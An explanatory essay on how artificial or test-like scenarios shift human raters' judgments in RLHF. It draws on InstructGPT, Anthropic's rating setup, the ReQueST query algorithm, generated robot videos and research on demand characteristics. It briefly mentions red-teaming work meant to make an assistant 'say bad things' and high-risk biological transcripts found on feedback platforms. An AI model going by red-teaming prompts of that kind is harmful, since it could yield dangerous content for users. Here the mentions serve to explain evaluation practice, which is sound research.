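# How artificial-seeming scenarios affect human feedback on AI systems

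## What do raters judge, and what makes a case seem artificial?

Developers of AI chatbots rely on human judgment both to train and to test their models. People rate a single answer or choose the better of two. Training a model on these judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many of the situations that people judge involve an invented user, request or emergency, and they often seem artificial. If people judge such cases differently from real ones, training can carry that difference into the model.

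A rater, called an "annotator" or "labeler" in many papers, is a person whose judgments of a model's outputs a developer uses as feedback. The rater judges a scenario, which is either a user's request with any context that comes with it or a described course of events. A scenario is artificial-seeming when the rater gets the impression that someone made it up for a test, whether or not anyone did.

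### From a verdict to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the standard method. Contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The model then produced several answers to the same prompt, and contractors ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer to a prompt a single score, which is higher for answers that raters would probably prefer. In the last step, the main model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the main model towards higher scores. This step used no human labels. The reward model's scores replaced the raters' judgments, so any habit in the raters' rankings carried over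 into the scores.

Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors a user's request and one of the model's answers. The contractors scored the answer from 1 to 7 and marked yes or no for each of a list of faults, such as harmful advice, sexual content or failure to follow the instruction. They then ranked four to nine answers to the same request. For borderline cases, the instructions told them to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. They had to imagine being the user, because they had not written the requests and had very little context beyond the text, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that a labeler's reading of a prompt may differ from what the user meant. The researchers also tried asking whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how the text would be used.

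Anthropic used a different procedure, which *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes. Crowdworkers typed the requests themselves, so they knew exactly how real each one was. They saw two replies, picked one and continued the conversation from there. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest reply. Others did red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults, and picked the more harmful reply.

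OpenAI found InstructGPT's raters, about 40 contractors, through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values in their models, found no further information about raters for GPT-4 and the work that followed. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert labour, took on 30,000 contractors in a year, at advertised rates from $10 an hour for bilingual speakers to $150 for finance experts. They grade a model's legal briefs or financial memos against detailed rubrics. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television writer describes a first assignment, which was to read a user's conversation with a chatbot, grade the reply from 1 to 5 according to a "bible" of rules,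 and justify the grade in writing. Ordinary users also judge responses. ChatGPT sometimes shows them two and asks which they prefer, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presumes that their answers will go into a future reward model.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people generated 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating fixed answers. Human judgments also feed safety classifiers, benchmarks and red-teaming exercises (*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, 2026), so a distortion in those judgments would affect more than training.

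### Four ways for a case to be artificial

People call a case artificial for several reasons that have little to do with one another.

A case is *hypothetical* when nothing real follows from the judgment, however believable the story is. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that a civil rights attorney can earn $400 an hour "with no client involved". If the attorney approves bad advice, no client immediately loses a lawsuit. The label eventually affects a model that may advise real people, but the attorney will never meet them or learn what happened.

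A case is *implausible* when the rater finds its facts or consequences hard to believe. Suppose a prompt includes the stipulation that a bomb will kill a thousand people unless the chatbot types an insult. The rater must take a stipulation as given, but may be unable to believe this one. Implausibility therefore depends on the reader. A list of symptoms that seems absurd to a layman may seem ordinary to a doctor.

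A case is *constructed* if somebody wrote it for the purpose. OpenAI had to ask its contractors to make up prompts for the first InstructGPT models, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 anything that looked like an instruction. Researchers also wrote the sample prompts in the paper, mimicking customers' requests. One is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, and nothing in its wording shows that it was made up.

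Raters can also *recognise some cases as tests*. Anthropic's red-teaming instructions were headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things", so everyone working under them knew it was a test. In other cases, raters have only the text to go on and may mistake a test for a real case or a real case for a test.

A case can be implausible, look like a test, be constructed, or be hypothetical, and each of these properties can occur without the others. A reviewer at a shop who decides which of two AI-drafted replies goes to each customer could meet them separately. One customer writes that lightning has struck her house twice in a week and ruined both of her new televisions. Her story is implausible but true, and she is waiting for the answer. Another customer, who is lonely, asks the chatbot whether it has a family. The reviewer could easily take this message for a test, since Anthropic suggested that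 very question to its crowdworkers as something to try. A manager who wants to check the service buys a kettle and asks for a refund. He constructed the case, but it is believable, nobody suspects it, and the shop pays a real refund if the reviewer approves. Finally, the reviewer might grade last month's ordinary letters after the customers have had their replies. Those cases are hypothetical because the grades can't change which reply was sent, but they have none of the other properties.

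One rater's work covered both ends of this range. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on people who train AI, follows a former journalist under the pseudonym Katya. On her first project, hundreds of workers invented questions a user might ask a chatbot and wrote ideal answers to them. No one told her whose model it was or what the project was for. On her next project, she assessed a chatbot's conversations with real users, though her assessments could not change the replies they had already received. Many of these users seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English.

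The properties tend to occur together, and a rater who suspects a test will often be right. The Next Web reports that Anthropic searched its feedback platforms for harmful biological content and found 440 high-risk transcripts from outside the company's own teams, all but 62 of which came from deliberate red teaming. An experiment that compares an invented, far-fetched, obviously staged dilemma with a real decision changes all of these properties at once, so researchers cannot tell which one affected the answers.

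The word "hypothetical" has another meaning in this field, easily confused with the one above. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts feedback along nine dimensions. One of these, target actuality, is whether the feedback is about something the person has observed. In the paper's running example of a household robot, "You made the carpet wet" has an observed target, while "You should walk around it" has a hypothetical one, since the robot has not done that yet. For a language model, rating a text the model produced counts as observed feedback, while writing a better answer or stating a general rule counts as hypothetical.

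By that definition, a verdict on the chatbot's reply to the bomb prompt is observed feedback, because the chatbot actually produced the reply, although the bomb was fictitious. An OpenAI contractor who wrote an example answer to a real customer's prompt was giving feedback with a hypothetical target, even though the case was not constructed. Metz and colleagues' distinction concerns the model's behaviour, not whether the situation around it is real, so a dataset can consist entirely of observed feedback even if every user in it is fictitious.

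### The judgment shift

The judgment shift is the systematic difference between how people judge a realistic case and how they judge an artificial-seeming one that is otherwise identical, with the same request and the same two replies.

Such a difference is possible because raters respond to more than what is on the screen. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who expects flawless driving prefers the cliff road, and a rater who expects mistakes prefers the detour, though both have seen the same two routes. In the paper's human study, priming people to change their beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. The study tested beliefs about the agent, so the result applies to beliefs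 about the scenario only by analogy. The analogy is close, though, because a rater who thinks that no user is waiting for the answer is weighing something other than what the prompt describes.

How a shift gets into a model is a matter of arithmetic. Developers commonly treat comparisons as following the Bradley–Terry model, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. It gives each reply a reward, r, and turns the gap between two rewards into a probability:

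P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

When the two rewards are equal, the formula predicts a 50% chance that a rater chooses A. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. Solving for that difference gives rA − rB = ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the observed share of raters who chose A. Training a reward model on comparisons moves the difference toward this value, because the training loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals P.

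In an invented example, a user asks how to open the lock on a garden shed. Reply A refuses and reply B explains. 60% of raters prefer the refusal when the scenario reads like an ordinary message, and 75% prefer it when the scenario reads like a test. The learned reward gap is ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 in the realistic case and ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in the artificial one. The judgment shift is therefore 15 percentage points, or 0.69 on the reward scale.

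How the larger gap affects the main model depends on how hard the developer trains it. Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward, weighted by β, for drifting from the starting model. If the two replies were the only ones possible, the best policy under that rule would multiply the starting odds of a refusal by exp(gap/β). With β = 0.5, a model that began by refusing half the time would end up refusing 69% of the time with the realistic labels and 90% with the artificial ones. With β = 0.02, the value OpenAI used, it would almost always refuse with either set of labels. When β is that small, the sign of the gap matters more than its size, so the dangerous shifts are those that change which reply most raters prefer.

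All this assumes that the reward model generalizes from the staged version to the ordinary one. A reward model that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt might apply the extra strictness only to prompts that look like tests. The formula doesn't predict whether this happens, so it would have to be tested.

Random error behaves differently from a shift. Raters disagree a great deal: the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Much of that is slips, tiredness and taste, and much of it washes out in a large sample. With 100 labels on the artificial version of the shed question, the estimated gap is 1.10 with a standard error of 0.23. With 10,000 labels the standard error falls to 0.02. The estimate is still 1.10. More labels of the same kind only make the developer surer of the wrong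 number, if 0.41 is the number wanted. (Careless clicking does leave a mark of its own. If a fifth of raters chose at random, 60% would become 58% and the gap would shrink to 0.32. But random clicks can only pull a share towards one half, never from 60% up to 75%.)

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the general version of this argument. They write that RLHF assumes that the rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling many raters recovers the truth when they disagree. Pooling reduces random error but not a distortion that all the raters share. In the two datasets they examined, inconsistency was systematic. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Because they were comparing more consistent raters with less consistent ones, the figure doesn't estimate the judgment shift, but it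 is a reason not to assume that errors cancel.

The usual check on a reward model won't reveal the problem either. Bai and colleagues compared their model's score gaps with crowdworkers' choices and found that, for helpfulness data, the two followed the Bradley–Terry curve closely. This check measures agreement with raters only on the kind of case they saw, so a reward model could pass it perfectly with a score gap of 1.10.

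Calling the difference a shift leaves open whether the realistic judgment is the correct one. That depends on what the developer wants raters for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgment, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority to decide on the public's behalf.

Artificiality could shift raters' judgments in three ways. A rater who recognises a test may guess its purpose and give the answer they think is wanted. A rater who doubts the story may, without saying so, judge a more believable version instead, such as one in which a bomb threat is a bluff. A rater who faces no consequences may choose differently from someone who has to live with the result.

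## Why are people asked to judge constructed cases, and when can they no longer answer?

Despite these problems, developers show raters constructed cases because the cases that matter most for safety seldom turn up in ordinary data, and nobody would want to stage some of them. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team gives examples in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). A robot should not put plastic on a stove or leave broken glass on the floor, but testing this in real life could injure someone or wreck the robot. The team used image and video models to generate the dangerous scenes instead.

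A rare case can also settle a question that common cases leave open, however many there are. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which a train will hit people on its track unless someone diverts it onto another. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, diverts the train whenever that reduces the number of victims. A deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong whatever they prevent, won't steer it into anybody. Suppose that in all the training data either one track is empty or the train is already on the track with fewer people. The two then agree every time, and a reward model trained on a million such cases could have learned either view. They disagree only when the train is heading for the larger group and somebody is standing on the other track. Reddy and colleagues'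 algorithm is designed to build that case and show it to a rater.

One such answer can be strong evidence of a rater's moral views, but a confusing or strange scene can weaken that evidence. For example, a developer might think a rater is equally likely to be a consequentialist or a deontologist, and expect consequentialists to divert the train 90% of the time and deontologists 10%. If the rater diverts it, the odds that she is a consequentialist rise from even to nine to one. If the scene baffles her and she picks at random, her answer is no evidence either way. If the scene is so strange that deontologists divert the train 80% of the time, while consequentialists still do so 90% of the time, the true odds are only nine to eight, but the developer still believes they are nine to one.

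### The blur between a 5 and a 7

Researchers ran into this difficulty long before chatbots. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) recounts an attempt, reported by Lang and Baum in 1992, to train a neural network to read handwritten digits using an algorithm that generated images and asked people which digit each one was. In Baum and Lang's earlier tests, an artificial network had classified the examples, and a network gives an answer for any input. But the algorithm typically asked people about "a random-looking blur midway between a '5' and a '7'", and their answers were so inconsistent that the attempt failed. Angluin and colleagues add that psychologists would have expected this, because people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends.

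The algorithm asked about blurs because they can locate the boundary between two categories in few questions. Suppose it blends a clear 5 with a clear 7, half and half, and asks a person which digit the result is. If the person answers 5, it blends that image with the 7 and asks again. Each answer halves the range in which the boundary can lie, so ten questions narrow it about a thousandfold. But each question is also harder for the person than the last, and by the tenth the image no longer shows a recognizable digit.

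Comparing two replies from a chatbot works in much the same way. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater's choice is hardest to predict when the two replies have equal rewards. If reply A is better by 2 points on the reward scale, 88% of raters choose it, and a handful of raters would be enough to show that it is better. If A is better by only 0.1, 52.5% choose it, and a developer would need about 1,600 raters to put that share two standard errors above half. If the artificiality of the case then shifts judgments against A by 0.2, the 88% falls only to 86%, but the 52.5% falls to 47.5%, so most raters choose the other reply. An algorithm that looks for close calls will therefore find the cases in which a small shift in judgment can reverse the result.

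However, a model may be unsure only because it has had no examples of a case that raters can readily judge, such as the trolley, about which many people already have an opinion. Researchers try to distinguish a lack of examples from real ambiguity by training several networks on the same labels and measuring how much they disagree. If one network gives reply A a 90% chance and another gives it 10%, the average is 50% and their mean divergence from that average is 0.37. If both give it 50%, the average is the same but the divergence is zero. In theory, then, an algorithm that looks for disagreement should skip an ambiguous case if every network puts the odds near 50%.

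In practice the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate, so an algorithm's own uncertainty can't reliably predict whether a rater will be able to answer. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight image classifiers with human labels on 10,000 small photographs and 3,572 faces. Their counts imply that when the classifiers disagreed, people were divided on 85% of the photographs and 88% of the faces, against 64% and 72% overall. A photograph counted as divided if even one of its 51 raters dissented, which is a low threshold. Disagreement among models was a weak sign that an image was harder for people. The correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025), a study of 29 models, likewise concludes that what is difficult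 for models need not be difficult for people.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, deliberately recreated Lang and Baum's problem. They steered an image generator towards digits that one classifier would label as, say, a 3 and another as a 7. People often can't recognise such images at all, so the researchers used a generator trained on real handwriting to keep the images closer to it. They showed the images to 400 people, excluded 154 of them based on check questions, and kept 116,715 answers to 19,943 images. People's answers varied substantially on more than half of the images.

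Some of the disagreement came from stable differences between people. When Wei and colleagues trained classifiers further on one participant's answers, the classifiers' predictions for that person improved in 241 of 246 cases. Training on the pooled answers also helped one classifier predict where people would disagree. The correlation between its uncertainty and human uncertainty rose from 0.08 to 0.74.

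Participants had to name a digit from 0 to 9, whatever they saw. Angluin and colleagues had proposed letting people answer "I don't know" and accepting any classification from the finished model in those cases, since nobody could be sure what a blur was. This is harmless for digits but would be less so for a request on the border between chemistry homework and weapons advice, where the model has to respond in some way and one of its options may be dangerous.

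One way to avoid this problem is to pick the most useful questions from real examples instead of constructing them. Freund, Seung and colleagues, writing in the same period as Lang and Baum, called building inputs from scratch the "constructive paradigm". They doubted how general its successes were, because each applied to one class of concepts. But picking from real examples can't produce a trolley dilemma if the data contain none.

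### ReQueST: paying for realism

Reddy and colleagues' method, ReQueST, still uses constructed queries but penalizes them for being unrealistic. It is meant to teach an agent, a program that acts in an environment, what a user wants without the agent having to do anything dangerous to find out.

First, the agent takes random actions in a training environment. A generative model learns from the record which situations occur and what each action leads to. It can then generate trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions, and give each trajectory τ a probability p(τ). Next, the algorithm composes trajectories, and the user labels every step as good, neutral or unsafe. Four networks learn to predict these labels, and the reward model averages their predictions and converts the result into a reward, using a fixed value for each label. The algorithm then uses what the networks have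 learned to compose new trajectories for the user to label, and repeats this process until the user is satisfied. The agent is deployed only after this, and it plans its actions to earn the highest predicted reward.

The algorithm composes four kinds of query. The examples come from Car Racing, a simple video game seen from above.

| What the query shows | What it is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
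| Behaviour on which the networks disagree most | Getting labels that are likely to change the reward model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Behaviour with the highest predicted reward | Catching bad behaviour that the reward model mistakes for good | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
| Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward | Adding examples of unsafe behaviour | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
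| Behaviour least like earlier queries | Covering more of what could happen | The car stands still |

For each kind, a function J(τ) scores how well a trajectory serves the purpose. The algorithm looks for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Less probable trajectories have a more negative log p(τ), and λ sets how much that lowers a query's score. Suppose query A has J = 5 and log p = −20, while query B has J = 3 and log p = −4. With λ = 0, A scores 5 and B scores 3. With λ = 0.05, A still scores higher, at 4.0 to 2.8, but with λ = 0.2, B scores higher, at 2.2 to 1.0. The two tie when 5 − 20λ = 3 − 4λ, or λ = 0.125, and above that value the algorithm selects B. B is e¹⁶, or nearly nine million, times as probable as A, so a developer who sets λ at 0.125 treats that difference as worth two points of J.

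In the formula, p(τ) measures how closely a query resembles what the agent encountered in training, which is only a proxy for whether a person can understand the query. The formula therefore penalises improbable queries whether they are clear, like a trolley dilemma, or meaningless, like a blur. Text adds another complication because a story can be fluent and easy to follow but impossible to believe, such as one about a bomb that only an insult can defuse.

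Reddy and colleagues tried different values of λ on three tasks, and the best value was different for each. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the training environment contained only 5 to 9 and the test only 0 to 4. An intermediate λ worked best. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. Here λ = 0 worked best, as the researchers had intended. They had designed the task as a sanity check in which only unrealistic queries could reveal the trap.

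The strictest setting worked best in Car Racing, where training and test conditions were the same. In this setting, which Reddy and colleagues write as λ = ∞, the algorithm could show only what the generative model predicted would follow from the car's actions. With the ordinary formula, even high values of λ had produced incomprehensible queries. To get understandable ones, the researchers had to start each query from a real recorded scene and restrict how the algorithm composed the rest.

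Constructed queries helped a lot when test conditions differed from training conditions. In the navigation task, ReQueST's reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state without the agent visiting one. Methods that showed the user only real behaviour from the training environment didn't learn to recognise any, and their agents failed 75% of the time. But when the researchers tested the MNIST and navigation models under training conditions, ReQueST did no better than those methods, and sometimes worse. Constructed queries are therefore of little use to a developer who expects future users to resemble current ones.

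All of the users in these experiments were simulated. In the navigation task, a program checked whether the agent's position lay inside the trap, so its answers were as reliable very close to the edge as anywhere else. For MNIST, the user was a classifier trained on all the labelled digits, and it would assign a digit to any blur. Lang and Baum's problem therefore could not arise. Reddy and colleagues sensibly suggest that realistic queries suited Car Racing partly because odd ones "can be difficult for the user to interpret and label", but their experiments did not test this with people. The best values of λ are therefore for a user who is never confused. With human raters, the best value would probably be higher wherever strange queries cause mistakes.

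### When people watch imagined footage

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues introduced human raters in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022), which tested ReQueST in a three-dimensional game. The agent had to collect apples without falling off the edge of a platform or, in another version, touching certain red blocks. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the game while trying to stay safe. A video model learned from their play to predict what the agent would see after any sequence of actions.

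The feedback took only ten hours. One contractor spent eight hours judging 500 clips of imagined play with random actions, and one contractor spent two hours judging 200 clips that the researchers had optimised for very high or very low predicted reward. The contractors drew a curve under each clip, rather than choosing labels, to show how well the agent was doing at every moment.

This was enough to train a competent agent, which ate two of the three apples on average. Training it to avoid the edge involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than training with a conventional method. The conventional agent fell more than 900 times before learning to avoid the edge, even in its best case. The falls during ReQueST's training happened when the contractors themselves slipped while exploring. So people can judge imagined footage well enough for a reward model to learn from their judgments, at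 least when they are judging how near an apple is.

The study provides much less evidence on whether contractors judged the generated footage as they would have judged real footage. Rahtz and colleagues did not have contractors rate recordings of real play for comparison, and they could not measure disagreement because each round had only one contractor. They report that poor footage harmed the feedback. Apples shimmered in and out of existence, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. Contractors also found it hard to judge distances consistently, though the researchers could not tell how much of this was due to the footage and how much to the difficulty of drawing precise curves.

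The contractors' instructions also hid some of the uncertainty. Contractors were to draw a zero if a clip became too blurry to follow, if no apple was in view, or if they weren't sure about a half-visible apple. The reward model therefore received the same number whether nothing was there or the contractor couldn't tell. If a blurry clip had contained an apple or a cliff edge, the model would have learned that the scene was neutral. The contractors were also following a written rule about distance, which leaves little room for the moral or practical judgment that chatbot raters have to make.

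The Gemini Robotics team came closer to comparing real cases with generated ones. They ran eight versions of a robot's control program on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both on real robots and in a video model. Human evaluators marked each eight-second generated video as a success or a failure. Their scores ranked the eight versions in nearly the same order as the real trials did, but the success rates were lower.

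Evaluators may have scored the robot more harshly because the footage looked odd, but errors in the video model could also have lowered the scores by making the robot fumble. The robot acted afresh in each world, so the evaluators weren't watching the same behaviour twice. The gap in scores may not matter much for choosing between versions, because their ranking stays the same if generated footage lowers every version's score by the same amount. It would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to know whether a robot was safe enough to use.

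Researchers would need real and imagined videos of the same actions to separate the two explanations. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) pairs each imagined video with a recording of the robot carrying out the same actions from the same starting point, in order to audit the rewards that a model predicts from the imagined one. If people scored both videos, the difference between their scores would show how much the imagined ones mislead them.

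Other recent projects ask people to judge the artificiality itself. For *WorldPhy* (2026), four annotators with experience in robotics scored about 2,000 generated robot videos for breaches of physics and for whether the robot followed its instruction. Because a breach can be brief and occupy little of the picture, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to explain each one reported, and the annotators rechecked any video where it could not. This catches careless marks, but it may also lead annotators to withdraw correct reports of breaches that the model missed. *WorldReward* (2026) includes 760 pairs of generated videos, with separate human labels for motion quality, picture quality and whether the footage follows the commanded camera movement. Separate labels like these would have let Rahtz's contractors mark a clip as unreadable without also calling the agent's behaviour neutral.

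### Choosing questions that people can answer

ReQueST's formula has a term for how informative a query would be and a term for how realistic it is, but none for whether the rater can answer it. Researchers still use the model's uncertainty to choose queries when training language models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) collects responses to each prompt from many models, predicts their rewards and how uncertain those predictions are, and uses both to choose which pair of responses to have annotated.

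In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of questions affects people's answers. Their raters compared short clips of a simulated walking figure and could skip any pair they found unclear. When the algorithm picked the pairs on which its networks disagreed most, raters answered 53% of them, and 67% of their answers matched the task's true reward. Mu and colleagues' own method first favours pairs similar to those people have found easy to tell apart. Raters answered 63% of the pairs it picked, and 87% of those answers were right. Per hundred questions, that is about 55 right answers and 8 wrong ones, compared with 36 and 18 for the other method. The experiment covered only one task, with three runs for each method. The clips came from an existing collection, so the figures show the effect of hard questions but not of invented ones, both of which Lang and Baum's raters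 had to face.

Questions can also be too easy. In a test with a programmed rater, Mu and colleagues had the algorithm choose only the pairs with the highest predicted clarity. The robot then turned a dial successfully 61% of the time, compared with 78% under their usual method, probably because the clearest pairs were too similar for it to learn anything new from them.

In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) train a robot to move in ways that people can compare more easily. They train a four-legged robot in several different ways and ask people which gait they prefer. A separate network learns from the pairs people couldn't decide between and predicts which future pairs they will be able to judge. The robot's reward then gives a weight of 0.4 to what people seem to like and 0.6 to being easy to tell apart from earlier gaits. The robot learned with fewer questions than under previous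 methods. A sharper picture would not help in every case, because, as Kadokawa and colleagues point out, a rater may see the difference between two gaits perfectly well and still have no preference if both are equally good or equally bad.

Some researchers instead replace human raters with AI models. *PRIMT* (2025) uses general-purpose models both to generate robot trajectories and to judge them. Like Baum and Lang's artificial network, these models can be made to produce an answer to any question, even one that a person couldn't answer.

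## Do people answer differently when they guess what a study is after?

People who understand a case may still give the answer they think the questioner wants. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes how far people will go to oblige an experimenter. Orne's group at Harvard Medical School studied hypnosis and needed a task so pointless that people who weren't hypnotised would refuse it or soon give up. The researchers gave each person about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each, took away the person's watch and promised to return eventually. After five and a half hours the participants were still working, and the experimenter gave up. The group then told people to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, but the participants still carried on for hours. Afterwards they said they had thought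 it was an endurance test or something similar.

In another trial, the experimenter asked some acquaintances for a favour and asked other people to take part in a brief experiment. Once they agreed, the experimenter asked both groups to do five push-ups. The first group typically replied "Why?" and the second typically replied "Where?" These trials were informal, with three or four people in a group, so they illustrate compliance without measuring it.

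Orne thought that volunteers comply because they want the study to succeed. Many asked him at the end whether they had ruined the experiment. A volunteer in the role he called the "good subject" works out what a study is meant to show and then behaves so as to support it, largely unconsciously. Orne called the clues that volunteers use demand characteristics, "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". They can come from campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter or the procedure. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the researcher expects a change.

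Orne also tested whether such cues alone could produce an effect. Other researchers had reported that people suffered when cut off from sights and sounds. Orne's team left people alone for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, so they were deprived of very little. One group had a red panic button, while the other had no button and believed they were the control group. The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, and six of the differences were significant at a lenient 10% threshold. A warning about disturbing content could conceivably have a similar effect on a rater who then reads a harmless request.

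Orne suspected that cues to a study's purpose influence people most when they convey it without making it obvious. A person who becomes fully aware of what the experimenter expects may try so hard to be honest that they err in the opposite direction.

### Guessing right, guessing wrong and resisting

A rater may guess a study's hypothesis wrongly, and may not want to help confirm it. The model in Corneille and Lush's *Sixty years after Orne’s American Psychologist article* covers both possibilities. Participants may know the hypothesis, be mistaken about it or have none, and those who have one may comply with it or react against it.

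A developer might use the request about opening a shed lock to find out whether the model refuses too often. A rater who guesses this and wants to help will favour the reply that explains. A rater who also wants to help but thinks the developer is checking for burglary advice will favour the refusal. Reactant raters do the opposite of what they think the developer wants, perhaps to assert their independence or because they find a dilemma absurd. If they mistake the purpose, they may accidentally give the answer the developer expects.

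Corneille and Lush also distinguish three ways of producing an answer. A rater who fakes picks the refusal without thinking it better. A rater who uses imagination chooses to picture a burglar at the shed and feels real alarm. In what they call phenomenological control, people generate a real experience to fit their expectations without realising that they are doing so. As an example, they cite a 1966 experiment in which participants had to say whether distilled water contained salt. It contained none, but about 30% said afterwards that they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt.

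Nobody has shown that raters do something similar. If they do, telling them to be honest won't help, because they will already be reporting what they experienced. Corneille and Lush apply the model to acquired likes and dislikes and to the rubber hand illusion, in which people feel that a fake hand is their own, whereas choosing between two written replies involves more deliberate reasoning.

Asking people afterwards what they had guessed is an unreliable check. Orne described a "pact of ignorance" in which participants know that admitting too much would spoil their data, and the experimenter doesn't want to lose the data either. Nichols and Maner (2008), in *The good-subject effect*, told participants the hypothesis at the start. Participants tended to confirm it, though this depended on their attitude to the experiment or the experimenter. According to Corneille and Lush, none of them admitted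 in the interview afterwards that they had known it. Questions can also suggest a hypothesis that had never occurred to the participant.

Orne's alternative was to recruit a separate group from the same population, show them the materials and explain the procedure without running it. He then asked what they thought the experimenter was trying to prove. A developer could do the same with the guidelines and cases. The group's guesses would show what the task suggests, but not whether working raters act on it.

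### The average effect and its spread

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effect sizes from 52 studies in which researchers varied explicit cues about what they expected. On average, the cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by a Hedges' g of 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). Hedges' g is the difference between two group means divided by the within-group standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If answers follow a bell curve, a g of 0.21 puts the average person who received the cue at the 58th percentile of those who did not.

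The true effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.28 between studies and 0.18 within them, or about 0.33 combined. The effect in a new study would probably fall between −0.46 and 0.89, the meta-analysis's prediction interval. If the true effects are normally distributed, about a quarter of them are negative, meaning the cue pushed people away from the hypothesis.

Suppose a reward model is trained on ratings in which 60% of raters prefer the refusal in the shed example, and each rater's choice depends on a normally distributed leaning towards one reply or the other. A cue that the developer wants caution would raise the share to 68% if it had the average effect. At the ends of the prediction interval, the share would be 42% or 87%, so a cue that backfired badly enough would reverse the majority. These figures apply results from psychology experiments to a rating task, which the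 studies did not test.

The average doesn't help a developer predict which of these outcomes will occur. According to the meta-analysis, researchers still need to test the mechanisms that might explain the variation.

### Online studies that found no effect

Political scientists often run experiments inside online surveys, and many disguise the purpose in case respondents give the answers they think the researchers want. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether the disguise was necessary. They repeated five known experiments in five surveys with more than 12,000 respondents. In one, people read an article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some versions stressed the group's right to free speech. In another, people said whether the United States should attack a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read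 that the country was a democracy, and others that it was not.

Mummolo and Peterson gave some respondents a hint about the hypothesis, told others outright, and in one survey told different groups to expect opposite results. They then compared each experiment's effect among people who had this information and people who didn't. If the free-speech article normally raised support for the rally by 10 points, say, but by 15 among people who knew the hypothesis, the demand effect would be 5 points. They found no reliable difference. In one experiment about partisan news, people who knew the hypothesis were slightly less likely to confirm it, but not when the researchers repeated the experiment.

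Mummolo and Peterson found that offering participants 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis changed the results in some cases. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, the offer increased the effect of calling the country a democracy by 14 percentage points. It increased the effect in an experiment on welfare by 5 points, which was borderline significant. The same offer had no detectable effect on respondents from the survey company Qualtrics, who also seemed to be less attentive.

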